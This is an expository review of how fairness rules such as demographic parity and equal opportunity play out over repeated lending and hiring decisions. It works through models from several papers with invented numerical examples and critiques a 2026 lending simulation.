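The rule that is better for group A after one round of lending can be worse after many. Each round changes how many people in a group would repay, so the next round starts from a different population. Several models of this process use fixed formulas for how selection changes people's later chances of success. In some of these models, demographic parity brings the two groups level, while equal opportunity leaves a lasting gap. In others, demographic parity holds group A back, or closes the gap only by pulling group B down.

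Instead of using a score, two of the models treat each person as "qualified" if they would succeed when selected and "unqualified" if they wouldn't. A group's q is the share of its members who are qualified. Most of the results concern the gap in q between the groups, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean group A has gained.

### When the bank can see who is qualified

In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) assume that the institution can tell exactly who is qualified. A bank with no fairness rule then lends to every qualified person and nobody else, which satisfies equal opportunity. Comparing demographic parity to having no rule therefore also compares it to equal opportunity.

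Let s₁ be the fraction of a group who are qualified and get a loan, and s₀ the fraction who are unqualified and get one. The qualified share in the next round is

q_next = q f₁(s₀, s₁) + (1 − q) f₀(s₀, s₁)

Here f₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and f₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on whom the bank selected from the person's own group, and each function is the same for both groups. The people can change between rounds. In college admissions, for example, q would describe each year's new applicants.

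The bank considers only its profit in the current round. It can meet demographic parity by lending to some unqualified people in group A or by refusing some qualified people in group B. Mouzannar and colleagues call the first over-acceptance and the second under-acceptance. With the bank's usual returns, over-acceptance costs the bank less if group A makes up less than a fifth of the customers.

Suppose that 40% of group A and 72% of group B are qualified at first, and that nine in ten qualified people stay qualified each round. An unqualified person has a 10% chance of becoming qualified if the bank lends to less than 60% of their group, and a 40% chance if it lends to more. (These figures are invented. Mouzannar and colleagues require smooth functions, but smoothing the jump slightly wouldn't change the results.)

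| Policy | Group A settles at | Group B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, or equal opportunity | 50% | 80% |
| Demographic parity by lending less to B | 50% | 50% |
| Demographic parity by lending more to A | 80% | 80% |

Under equal opportunity, group A's selection rate never reaches 60%, so the group stays at the lower level. Demographic parity makes the groups equal in both rows, but in the second row it doesn't help group A and lowers group B by 30 percentage points. Group A's share of the customers determines which row applies. Under demographic parity, both groups end at 80% if that share is 19%, and at 50% if it is 21%.

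Mouzannar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assume that a qualified person is at least as likely to stay qualified as an unqualified person is to become qualified. Under-acceptance then leads to equality from almost any starting point, but at the level group A would have reached with no rule. Over-acceptance doesn't always lead to equality, but when it does, both groups end at the level group B would have reached with no rule.

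A bank that considers only the next round has no reason to choose the policy in the third row. In the first round, over-acceptance costs it 128 units per 100 members of group A, because it lends to 32 people who default. But the gap between the groups halves each round, and by the tenth round the growing number of good customers in group A has put the bank ahead in total.

### How demographic parity can break equality

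Another version of the example changes how unqualified people respond. They have a 40% chance of becoming qualified, whatever their group's selection rate, unless more than 20% of the group are unqualified people who receive loans. The chance then falls to 10%. With no fairness rule, the bank never lends to anyone unqualified, so both groups settle at 80% qualified.

If group A makes up a tenth of the customers, demographic parity leads the bank to lend to 32 unqualified people per 100 members of the group in the first round. The qualified share then settles at 50% in group A and 80% in group B. The rule creates a permanent gap between groups that would have become equal without it, and once the shares settle, the bank lends to 30 unqualified people per 100 in group A every round. If the bank had instead complied by lending less to group B, both groups would still have reached 80%.

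Mouzannar and colleagues connect over-acceptance to the mismatch debate in college admissions. They think both sides could be right, depending on whether accepting less qualified people eventually makes the groups equally qualified. Their model shows what each side must assume about f₀ and f₁, but they didn't estimate either function from data.

### When the bank can't see who is qualified

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) point out that both that model and a related one by Williams and Kolter (2019) assume that the institution knows who is qualified and that equally qualified people respond to a decision in the same way in both groups. Their model drops both assumptions. The bank sees only a score, and sets its thresholds each round by the same conditions as in the one-round model.

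Each group has four transition probabilities, T_yd, where y is 1 if the person is qualified now and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the bank gives the person a loan and 0 if not. For instance, T₀₁ is the chance that an unqualified person who gets a loan is qualified in the next round.

Let a₁ be the group's true positive rate and a₀ the fraction of its unqualified members whom the bank selects. The chances of being qualified in the next round are then

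k₁ = a₁T₁₁ + (1 − a₁)T₁₀ for someone who is qualified now

k₀ = a₀T₀₁ + (1 − a₀)T₀₀ for someone who isn't

and the group's qualified share becomes q k₁ + (1 − q) k₀. It stops changing when as many people lose their qualification as gain it:

q(1 − k₁) = (1 − q)k₀, or q = k₀ / (k₀ + 1 − k₁)

This level is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the thresholds respond smoothly to changes in q. They assume there is only one when they compare the rules.

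Being selected can make people more likely to be qualified later, perhaps because a loan gives them resources (a "leg-up" response), or less likely, because they already have what they wanted (a "lack of motivation" response). The invented figures below show what happens when a bank raises its selection rate from 60% to 80% for a group's qualified members and from 20% to 40% for its unqualified members.

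| Response to selection | T₀₀ | T₀₁ | T₁₀ | T₁₁ | Long-run q, lower rates | Long-run q, higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Lack of motivation | 30% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Mixed, milder harm | 20% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 56.3% | 57.1% |
| Mixed, greater harm | 20% | 5% | 80% | 90% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

In the mixed rows, a loan helps people who are qualified and harms people who aren't, which most closely matches Liu and colleagues' lending model. Zhang and colleagues prove theorems only for the two pure responses. They warn that in the mixed cases a small change in the inputs can reverse the conclusion, as it does between the last two rows.

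The third row also shows that the ranking after one round can later reverse. If 40% of the group are qualified at the start, 44.8% are qualified after one round at the higher selection rates, compared with 45.2% at the lower rates. The extra loans would therefore seem harmful in a study of only one round. But as more of the group become qualified, more of the extra loans go to qualified people, and from the sixth round the group is better off with the higher rates.

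### The same rule narrows or widens the gap

Suppose first that scores have the same distribution in both groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people, but the groups have different transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that both fairness rules narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged if the response is a leg-up. If the response is a lack of motivation, both rules widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The same group stays behind in either case.

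The theorem doesn't rank the two rules, but their numerical examples do. The table gives the long-run gap in percentage points for two of them:

| Response | No rule | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Lack of motivation | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |

In all 18 examples of this kind that Zhang and colleagues list, demographic parity changes the gap more than equal opportunity does. Because qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups, equal true positive rates require a single threshold for everyone. Group A has fewer qualified members, so equal selection rates require a lower threshold for group A than for group B. Demographic parity therefore selects more of group A than equal opportunity does, which increases the effect of selection on that group, whether helpful or harmful.

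Now suppose that the groups respond alike, but unqualified people in group A tend to score lower than unqualified people in group B. Equal opportunity again sets one threshold for both groups, so fewer of group A's unqualified members pass it and get the leg-up. Zhang and colleagues prove that equal opportunity then narrows the gap without closing or reversing it, provided that the institution gains enough from a success relative to its loss on a failure. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or put group B behind. In one of their examples, the gap is 26.4 points with no rule, 17.4 under equal opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity. Demographic parity puts group B behind in five of their nine examples, but never by more than 0.06 points.

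Either rule can also cause inequality between groups that would have become equally qualified without it. When scores are distributed differently in the two groups, the most profitable policy can give equally qualified groups different selection rates and different true positive rates, so either rule would force the bank to change its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such pair of score distributions, some transition probabilities would make the groups equally qualified without a rule but unequally qualified under either one. Equal opportunity can't have this effect when the bank sees qualifications perfectly, because the most profitable policy already satisfies it.

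### The credit records again

Zhang and colleagues also simulated repeated lending with the Federal Reserve's credit data. The initial repayment rate was 34% for Black borrowers and 76% for white borrowers. When both groups responded to loans in the same way, demographic parity generally equalized the repayment rates. Equal opportunity did so only if qualified people who were refused a loan usually stayed qualified. If they usually didn't, equal opportunity widened the gap as loans became more helpful to unqualified people.

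This seems to reverse the result of the one-round simulation on the same records, in which demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score and equal opportunity didn't, but the two simulations also make different assumptions about borrowers who can't repay. In the one-round simulation, Liu and colleagues took 150 points off a borrower's score for a default. Zhang and colleagues assumed a leg-up response throughout, so even a borrower who can't repay is at least as likely to be qualified next time as if the bank had refused the loan. They based this assumption partly on studies of group lending, which had found that training and good leadership improved repayment. Their simulation is therefore evidence more about lending that comes with effective support than about ordinary loans.

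When Zhang and colleagues simulated Black borrowers as less likely than white borrowers to become or stay qualified, the inequality grew. Some populations may never stabilize. In a separate simulation using criminal records, with no fairness rule, reoffending rates oscillated indefinitely in 29% of the cases that assumed a lack-of-motivation response.

### A fixed number of places

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) describes a setting in which only demographic parity prevents lasting inequality. An institution gives a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores, and only those people count as successes. The institution therefore makes no mistakes, and it satisfies equal opportunity and almost every other common definition of fairness.

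Scores within each group follow an exponential distribution, in which most people have low scores and a few have very high ones. If μ is a group's mean and P the fraction of its members who get a place, then

μ_next = (1 − ℓ)μ + cP

The leak rate ℓ is the fraction of the score that people lose each round, for example because living expenses use up their savings. The constant c measures how much selection adds to the group's mean.

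In Paaßen and colleagues' example, the disadvantaged group has 100 members, the other group has 200, and there are 50 places. The leak rate is 0.5 and c is 5. If both means are 5/3, a sixth of each group gets a place and the means don't change. But if the disadvantaged group's mean is 1.60 and the other group's is 1.70, the other group gets slightly more than its share of the places, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.14 after one round and 0.20 after two. Eventually the disadvantaged group's mean falls to zero and the other group's settles at 2.5. Nobody in the disadvantaged group then counts as a success, so refusing them all doesn't violate equal opportunity.

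Demographic parity stops this cycle by giving a sixth of each group a place every round. Both means move to cP/ℓ, or 5/3, whatever their starting values. From then on, choosing the best people in each group is the same as choosing the best people overall, so the rule doesn't reduce accuracy.

The result depends on the assumption that selection always helps the group. Under demographic parity, the institution at first selects some people in the disadvantaged group who don't count as successes, but they raise the group's mean as much as anyone else would, so there is no harm threshold. The number of places also fixes the total benefit. In the long run, all the scores add up to 500 under either policy, so demographic parity only redistributes them between the groups, and the better-placed group's mean falls by a third.

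Scarcity matters as well. Near equality, the formula multiplies the gap each round by

1 − ℓ + ℓ ln(m/n)

where m is the number of people and n the number of places. In the example this is about 1.4. It is greater than 1 only if there are places for fewer than about 37% of the people. With more places than that, a small gap closes without any rule, although a group that starts far enough behind can still end at zero.

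Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not be realistic, and offer it as proof that such settings can exist. The model fits a competition for jobs better than lending, because a borrower's ability to repay doesn't depend on being among the 50 best applicants.

Where small gaps grow, luck alone could push one of two equal groups into decline. Paaßen and colleagues track only expected numbers, which leaves out chance. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) includes chance in a different model with limited places. In one version, the groups always return to parity in the long run, but random events can drive them apart first. According to the paper, such events can have large and lasting effects in small populations.

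### Equal opportunity in a long lending simulation

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and others, 2020) extended the 2018 lending problem to many rounds. Srinivasan's description of the software behind the paper, *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), reports a comparison between a bank that only maximises profit and one that also meets equal opportunity. The comparison didn't include demographic parity.

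The simulation runs for 100 steps, and the scores change after each one. Other experiments have since built on *Fairness Is Not Static*. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) uses a modified version of the software and represents each group by the share of its members at each of five credit scores. A repayment moves a fixed share of the group to a higher score, and a default moves it to a lower one.

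Under equal opportunity, the bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than it would have set to maximise profit. The extra defaults lowered the group's scores and left a wider credit gap than under profit maximisation, but the group also received many more loans. Srinivasan concludes that equal opportunity could be better or worse for the group, depending on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or loans. Counting loans is the more generous measure, since it values a loan that ends in default as much as one that the borrower repays.

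The fall in scores is a worse result for equal opportunity than the one from the one-round simulation on American credit data, where the rule did about as well as profit maximisation. The fall is still consistent with the 2018 theory. The two simulations start from different populations, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

The long simulation also revealed a problem with equal opportunity that can't arise in a single round. The bank equalised the true positive rates at every step, but they weren't equal over the whole run. An invented example with 100 applicants from each group per year shows why:

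| | Group A would repay | Group B would repay | True positive rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 72 | 50% |
| Year 2 | 20 | 80 | 90% |

Over the two years, the bank lends to 38 of the 60 would-be repayers in group A, or 63%, and to 108 of the 152 in group B, or 71%. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no gap. It appears in the combined figures because a larger share of group A's would-be repayers than of group B's came in the year when the bank was strict. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

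Demographic parity can have the same problem if the number of applicants changes. But if each group has 100 applicants every year, equal selection rates each year guarantee equal rates overall.

### The assumption behind each result

| Model | Assumption that decides the ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouzannar and colleagues | How a group responds when the bank selects its unqualified members | Demographic parity can lift group A to group B's level or hold it below. If the bank complies by refusing people in group B, group A gains nothing. |
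| Zhang and colleagues | Whether selection makes people more or less likely to be qualified later | In their examples with equally informative scores, demographic parity narrows the gap more than equal opportunity if selection helps, and widens it more if selection harms. |
| Paaßen and colleagues | Every selection raises the group's mean, and places are scarce | Demographic parity prevents lasting inequality. Equal opportunity doesn't. |
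| D'Amour and colleagues | A default lowers the borrower's score | Equal opportunity widens the credit gap but gives the disadvantaged group more loans. |

The models differ most in how they treat people who are selected and then fail. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, these people help their group as much as people who succeed do, but in the lending simulation they hurt it. This assumption matters more for demographic parity than for equal opportunity whenever demographic parity selects more of group A's weaker candidates. Zhang and colleagues concede that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure. They had no records that followed real people through repeated decisions, and instead used a single set of credit records and supplied the changes from one round to the next themselves.

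## When people change their effort or stop applying

The models of repeated decisions discussed so far use a fixed formula for how selection changes people. Economists have also studied people who decide whether to become qualified by weighing the effort and expense against the better chance of selection. A fairness rule can strengthen or weaken their incentive to qualify.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

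Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model employers who choose workers for a demanding, well-paid job:

1. Each worker decides whether to pay a cost to become qualified. Costs vary from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.
2. The employer sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker is qualified.
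3. The employer sets a hiring standard for each group, which is stricter if it believes that fewer of the group's members are qualified.
4. In equilibrium, these beliefs are correct, given how workers respond to the standards.

A hired worker gains w whether or not they are qualified. As before, let a₁ be the group's true positive rate and a₀ the fraction of its unqualified members who are selected. Then

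expected gain from qualifying = w(a₁ − a₀)

and workers qualify if their cost is no higher than this.

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test whose result can be pass, fail or unclear. With the following invented numbers, the model reproduces the 40% and 72% success rates of the original lending example. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the job is worth 0.8. Half of qualified workers pass and half get an unclear result, while 90% of unqualified workers fail and 10% get an unclear result. Like the bank, an employer gains 1 from a good choice and loses 4 from a bad one, so it hires only workers who are at least 80% likely to be qualified.

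If employers believe that 72% of group B are qualified, a group B worker with an unclear result has a 93% chance of being qualified, and employers hire that worker. Qualifying then raises a worker's chance of being hired from 10% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.72, so 72% of the group qualify. If employers believe that only 40% of group A are qualified, a group A worker with an unclear result has a 77% chance of being qualified, and employers reject that worker. Qualifying then raises the chance of being hired from zero to 50%, which is worth 0.40, so 40% of the group qualify. Both beliefs are therefore correct, even though the groups started out identical.

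### Two outcomes of equal hiring rates

Coate and Loury then suppose employers must hire the same fraction of each group, as demographic parity requires. In the example, employers had been hiring 74.8% of group B and 20% of group A. If group A makes up a tenth of the workers, the cheapest way to comply is to hire everyone in group A whose result was unclear and 53% of those who failed.

Failing the test now matters much less, so the gain from qualifying drops to 0.336 and fewer people in group A qualify. Employers must then hire even more of those who fail, and group A's qualified share eventually settles at 28%. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. Employers still correctly believe that group A is less qualified, and the gap is wider than before. Both groups could in theory stay at 72%, but any small shortfall in group A would grow until its share reached 28%.

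The rule works much better if the job is worth only 0.3 and a bad hire costs the employer 1 instead of 4:

| | Job worth 0.8, bad hire costs 4 | Job worth 0.3, bad hire costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group B qualified | 72% | 27% |
| Group A qualified, no rule | 40% | 15% |
| Group A workers hired after failing, at first | 53% | 14% |
| Group A qualified after one round of equal hiring | 33.6% | 23.2% |
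| Group A qualified in the long run | 28% | 27% |

In both columns, group A gains because employers now accept unclear results, and loses some of its incentive because they also accept failures. In the second column, the gain is larger. Once 27% of group A are qualified, employers treat the two groups alike by choice, so the government can drop the rule. In the first column, dropping the rule would send employers back to rejecting unclear results from group A.

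With this test and a small group A, the result depends on whether more than half of group B is qualified. As the qualified share of group B rises, employers have to hire more group A applicants who failed the test to match group B's hiring rate.

Coate and Loury also give a condition that covers other tests. A stricter standard excludes some workers but may lead others to qualify. If the fraction hired always falls as the standard rises, even after workers adjust, then each hiring rate corresponds to a single standard, so equal rates require equal standards and the stereotype disappears. Otherwise, one group can face an easier standard than another and still be hired at the same rate, and the stereotype can survive. As a rough guide, the rule works if test results are only weakly related to whether a worker is qualified, or if qualifying isn't worthwhile for the average worker even under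 the best incentives.

Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that employers may also come to view the two groups equally by lowering their opinion of group B instead of raising their opinion of group A, which can leave both groups worse off.

Coate and Loury prefer to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the better job, because this raises the reward for qualifying at any standard. Paying employers to hire them can lower standards too far, just as a quota can. But if employers distrust a group so much that they hire none of its members for the better job, nobody in the group would invest in qualifying for a bonus they didn't expect to receive, and a quota may be the only way to make progress. Some experimental evidence is more favourable to paying employers. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created discrimination among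 players acting as firms and workers, and found that hiring subsidies of various sizes and durations practically eliminated it. In Coate and Loury's model, though, the gains from a small subsidy disappear once it ends.

### What equal opportunity does to the same incentives

Equal opportunity avoids the patronizing outcome in the first example. With no rule, the true positive rate is 100% in group B and 50% in group A. To equalize the rates, employers only have to hire the group A workers whose results are unclear. They don't have to hire anyone who failed, because no qualified worker fails. Qualifying is then worth 0.72 in group A too, and 72% of the group qualify.

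Equal opportunity generally means a single standard here, as in Zhang and colleagues' examples, because qualified workers have the same distribution of test results in both groups. Coate and Loury agree that such a "color-blind" policy would equalise incentives, but they set it aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer relied on in each decision. Auditing true positive rates would be no easier, since the auditor would need to know which rejected workers were qualified.

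Equal opportunity is less effective if the test works differently in the two groups, because it equalises the true positive rate, a₁, but not the false positive rate, a₀. Suppose that 40% of unqualified workers in group A get an unclear result, instead of 10%. If the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, qualifying is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48 in group A and 0.72 in group B, so the gap remains. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) objects to the assumption of identical distributions because real ones differ between groups.

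In the first example, the better rule for group A also depends on what counts as a benefit. Under equal opportunity, 72% of the group are qualified in the long run, compared with 28% under demographic parity. But employers hire 74.8% of group A under either rule, and fewer workers pay to qualify under demographic parity. Average pay minus the cost of qualifying is 0.56 under demographic parity, 0.34 under equal opportunity and 0.08 with no rule. In the model, only the employer bears the cost of a bad hire. If failing at the job also hurt the worker, as a default hurts a borrower, demographic parity would look much worse.

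People can also raise a score without becoming better qualified. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who can choose between genuine improvement and easier but less effective manipulation, such as cheating on an exam. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fairness rule that lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold reduces genuine improvement in that group and increases manipulation by its unqualified members. The result applies to both rules and doesn't rank them. The incentive to improve should fall more under whichever rule lowers the threshold further, which is demographic parity in the original lending example.

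The outcome also depends on whether the institution expects people to respond. In simulations based on American credit scores, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that applying a fairness rule could weaken the disadvantaged group's incentives if the firm ignored these responses. A firm that anticipated them could satisfy the same rule and preserve or even strengthen those incentives.

### Parity at the point of entry

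Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about demographic parity. In their model, both groups have the same spread of ability, but qualifying is harder in a group with a worse reputation, meaning that fewer of its members have recently done well at work. Hu and Chen reason that members of that group have less access to the resources that help people qualify.

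Workers first choose how much to invest in education. Firms in a temporary labour market see that investment and must hire the same fraction of each group. The workers they hire build a record of good and bad results and later move to a permanent market, where firms judge them only on that record. The results also affect the group's reputation, which changes the cost of education for the next generation.

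Hu and Chen prove that the two groups end up with equal reputations. Under demographic parity, the workers who enter from each group have the same spread of ability, so the groups' results differ only because fewer of one group's workers are qualified. The gap in results is smaller than the gap in qualifications. For example, if qualified workers produce good results 81% of the time and unqualified workers 60%, a 20-point gap in qualifications causes only about a 4-point gap in results. The smaller gap in results then reduces the next generation's gap in costs. Eventually firms would hire equally without the rule, so it no longer has any effect.

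The proof also works only if the last step doesn't widen the gap again. Hu and Chen argue that it doesn't, because equal hiring keeps each group's reputation in proportion to its workers' results. But the argument seems to require a limit on how strongly reputation affects investment. If a small difference in reputation caused a very large difference in who qualified, the gap could persist.

With a single investment standard for everyone, group A can stay behind permanently. Its members face higher costs, so only the most able reach the standard, few of them get hired, and the group's reputation stays low. Hu and Chen prove that equal hiring leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than in this outcome if firms in the permanent market still want more skilled workers at the highest wage they will pay. If demand is already met, additional skilled workers from group A can lower everyone's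 wages. The comparison also covers only permanent jobs, so it leaves out the loss to group B workers who no longer get temporary jobs and would not have won permanent ones anyway.

Demographic parity doesn't produce a patronizing equilibrium here because firms can see investment. Group A's standard may be lower than group B's, but workers who invest nothing don't get hired. In Coate and Loury's model, employers meet the quota by hiring people who failed the test, which rewards workers for not investing.

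Equal opportunity may have no effect in this setting. People who expect to miss the standard don't invest. If that leaves them unqualified, every qualified person gets hired and the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, even under the single standard that keeps group A behind. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, group A falls behind because employers treat equally qualified people differently. Equal opportunity corrects that unequal treatment, but it doesn't correct a difference in how hard it is to become qualified.

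The worry about lower effort also weakens when people compete for a limited number of places. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) proves that, in such a contest, demographic parity always makes the previously under-represented group try harder than it would with no rule. Its members compete with one another for a set share of the places, so they can't count on getting one without effort.

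### People who never apply

Both rules equalise rates only among the people who apply. Suppose that half of group A in the original lending example don't apply because they expect a refusal. The bank sees 50 applicants, 20 of whom would repay. If it lends to 15 of those 20, it can report a true positive rate of 75%, the same as for group B, but it has reached only 37.5% of the people in group A who would repay. If it lends to 30 of the 50 applicants, it can report a selection rate of 60%, even though only 30% of group A has a loan.

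Palit and colleagues released a lending simulator called Eutopia in July 2026 to study this kind of response. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from American census records. Each person has a fixed chance of default between 5% and 25%, with the same spread of risk in both groups. A repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth. A group applies more often when it is richer than average and when the lender has recently approved its members.

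The lender is a program that learns by trial and error and takes into account how its decisions change who applies. Palit and colleagues trained it for 1,000 episodes and then let it lend for 3,000 more, with 200 rounds of decisions in each. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which are different starting points for the simulation's random numbers. The main results, with the spread between seeds, were:

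| What the lender maximised | Profit, compared with profit alone | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 100% | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.7 |
| Profit minus a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 99% | 1,087 ± 332 | 4.0 |
| Profit minus a penalty on the wealth gap | 65% | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 |

The gap, measured in thousands of simulated dollars, started at about 13. With the equal opportunity penalty, the lender approved about 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The share of women receiving a loan in a given episode peaked early at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

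Equal opportunity had little effect because the lender satisfied it almost immediately. Once the lender is within the allowed limit, the program lowers the weight on the penalty for violating the rule, and this weight fell to almost nothing within the first 40 of 3,000 episodes. After that, the lender was essentially maximising profit. The simulation's rule also differs slightly from equal opportunity as defined here, because it counts people as creditworthy if their records predict a high income, not if they would repay.

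Much of the gap comes from how Eutopia models applications. A group whose wealth is 10% above the average has a base application rate 20% above normal, so the richer group borrows more and its lead in wealth grows. Even when the lender approved every application, the final gap was 3,263. No rule about how applicants are treated can remove an inequality that comes from who applies, but Palit and colleagues chose the strength of this effect rather than estimating it from real borrowers.

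### How secure the simulation's results are

Palit and colleagues obtained the figure of 46.5 with a fixed weight on the wealth gap, which they set by hand. When the program adjusted the weight automatically, as it did for equal opportunity, the gap was 71.9 ± 298 and profit fell to 17% of the maximum.

Averaging across seeds also makes that second result look better than it is, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and these differences partly cancel out. The average size of the gap within a single run was 252, still far below 1,087. But the advantage wasn't robust. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response to lending, the average gap rose to 1,201 ± 1,193, and the gap stayed small in only some runs.

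In the main experiment, the wealth gap shrank both because women gained more and because men gained less. The reported figures imply that women's average wealth rose by about 320 under profit alone, 360 with the equal opportunity penalty and 750 with the fixed penalty on the wealth gap. Men's average gain fell from about 1,490 under profit alone to 780 with the fixed penalty.

### Whether Eutopia refutes the 2018 finding

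The penalty on the wealth gap works well in one simulation, but it can't contradict the 2018 results of Liu and colleagues, which concern two other rules, demographic parity and equal opportunity. Palit and colleagues are therefore wrong to say, citing the 2018 paper, that the penalty "finally refutes the delayed impact of fairness". Liu and colleagues themselves argued for looking at outcomes directly.

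The simulation also couldn't have produced the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. Eutopia has no harm threshold, because borrowers face no penalty for defaulting. Adding the penalty from the 2018 paper still wouldn't produce the harm, because everyone in Eutopia has at least a 75% chance of repaying, which is above the borrower's break-even point of 67%. A test would need applicants who are likely enough to default that a loan hurts them on average.

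Equal opportunity didn't do relative harm either. Palit and colleagues describe its result as a reproduction of delayed impact, but women gained slightly more under it than under profit alone, and the two wealth gaps differ by well less than the variation between seeds. The rule failed to help, which is a different problem from the one in the 2018 paper.

Eutopia also doesn't show which of the two rules is better, because Palit and colleagues never trained a lender to meet demographic parity. Their equal opportunity lender nearly met it anyway, with approval rates for women and men that differed by only about one percentage point. A penalty for unequal approval rates would therefore probably have shrunk just as quickly, while women kept applying less.

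## Choosing thresholds by their effect on the group instead of by parity

A regulator that wants to raise group A's average score could ask the bank to pursue that aim directly. Liu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to both parity rules, and the penalty on the wealth gap in the Eutopia simulation is a later version of the same idea. The bank would then need to estimate Δ, the expected score change from a loan, which neither parity rule requires.

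### A budget for helping group A

In Liu and colleagues' version, the bank chooses group A's loans to

maximise Δμ_A, subject to U^MaxUtil − U < δ

Here U is the bank's profit, U^MaxUtil is its profit with no fairness rule, and δ is the most profit it may give up. Group B keeps its profit-maximising threshold.

The bank still does best to lend to the highest scorers first, so it only has to choose a selection rate. As it raises group A's rate above the profit-maximising level, its profit falls. The group's average rises until the rate reaches β*, the top of the outcome curve. The bank should therefore keep lending until it reaches β* or runs out of budget. This is Proposition 4.2:

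β = min(β*, β^max)

where β^max is the highest rate the budget allows.

In the original lending example, where group A makes up a tenth of the customers, β* is 40%. The bank loses half a unit on each loan to someone with a score of 660, so a budget of 6 units per thousand customers pays for 12 such loans. These loans raise group A's selection rate from 10% to 22% and its average gain from 5.25 points to 6.15. A budget of 15 units is enough to reach 40%. With a budget of 65, which is what demographic parity costs, the bank would still stop at 40% and keep the other 50 units.

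With a large enough budget, the results for the four invented populations are:

| Population (group A is 10% of customers) | No rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Outcome-based policy | Cost of outcome-based policy per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +5.25 | −9 | +7.5 | +7.5 | 15 |
| Case 1 | +25.5 | −30 | +23.8 | +25.5 | 0 |
| Case 2 | +25.5 | +3.5 | −3.0 | +25.5 | 0 |
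| Case 3 | +25.5 | +31.1 | +31.1 | +31.1 | 7.5 |

In Cases 1 and 2, nobody the bank refuses would gain from a loan on average, so the best policy is to change nothing. If the estimate of Δ is right, the outcome-based policy cannot leave group A worse off than profit maximisation, because the bank can always keep its profit-maximising threshold.

Group A's share of the customers also matters less under the outcome-based policy. Demographic parity leads to excessive lending when the share is small, because the bank wants to protect the profit it makes on group B. With the outcome-based policy, a small share only lets the bank lend to a larger fraction of group A on the same budget, and the bank still stops at β*.

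### Penalties in place of strict rules

A regulator could also keep a parity rule but enforce it less strictly. Liu and colleagues describe a bank that maximises

U − λ Φ(gap)

where the gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, or between their true positive rates for equal opportunity. Φ turns the gap into a penalty and λ sets its weight. With λ at zero, the bank simply maximises profit. As λ grows, its policy moves towards the one it would choose under the strict rule, and group A's rate never moves back.

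If Φ is just the size of the gap, the bank reaches full compliance at a finite weight. Below that weight, it lends to group A until

g_A u_A / w_A + λ = 0

For demographic parity w_A is 1, so the bank acts as if each loan to group A came with a bonus of λ/g_A. In the original example, with profit measured per customer, the penalty has these effects:

| Weight λ | Group A's rate, demographic parity penalty | Change in A's average | Group A's rate, equal opportunity penalty | Change in A's average |
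|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.029 | 10% | +5.25 | 10% | +5.25 |
| 0.029 to 0.05 | 10% | +5.25 | 40% | +7.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 40% | +7.5 | 40% | +7.5 |
| Above 0.25 | 60% | −9 | 40% | +7.5 |

The rates jump because the example has only four scores. With a smooth distribution, they would rise gradually.

A demographic parity penalty with a weight of 0.1 gives group A its best possible result, while strict parity harms the group. But choosing that weight requires knowing roughly where the outcome curve peaks, and a regulator who knows that could use the outcome-based policy instead.

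### A guarantee without a formula for Δ

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows Δ. ELF (short for Enforcing Long-term Fairness), an algorithm by Weber and colleagues, instead learns from records of past decisions and what later happened to the people concerned, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The user sets a minimum average outcome for a group and an acceptable chance of error, say 10%. ELF then works in three steps:

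1. It splits the records into two parts and uses the first to train an accurate classifier that seems likely to meet the minimum.
2. It estimates from the second part what would have happened under the new classifier, giving more weight to decisions that the new classifier would make more often than the old one did. If the old system approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one always would, each approved applicant of that kind counts twice.
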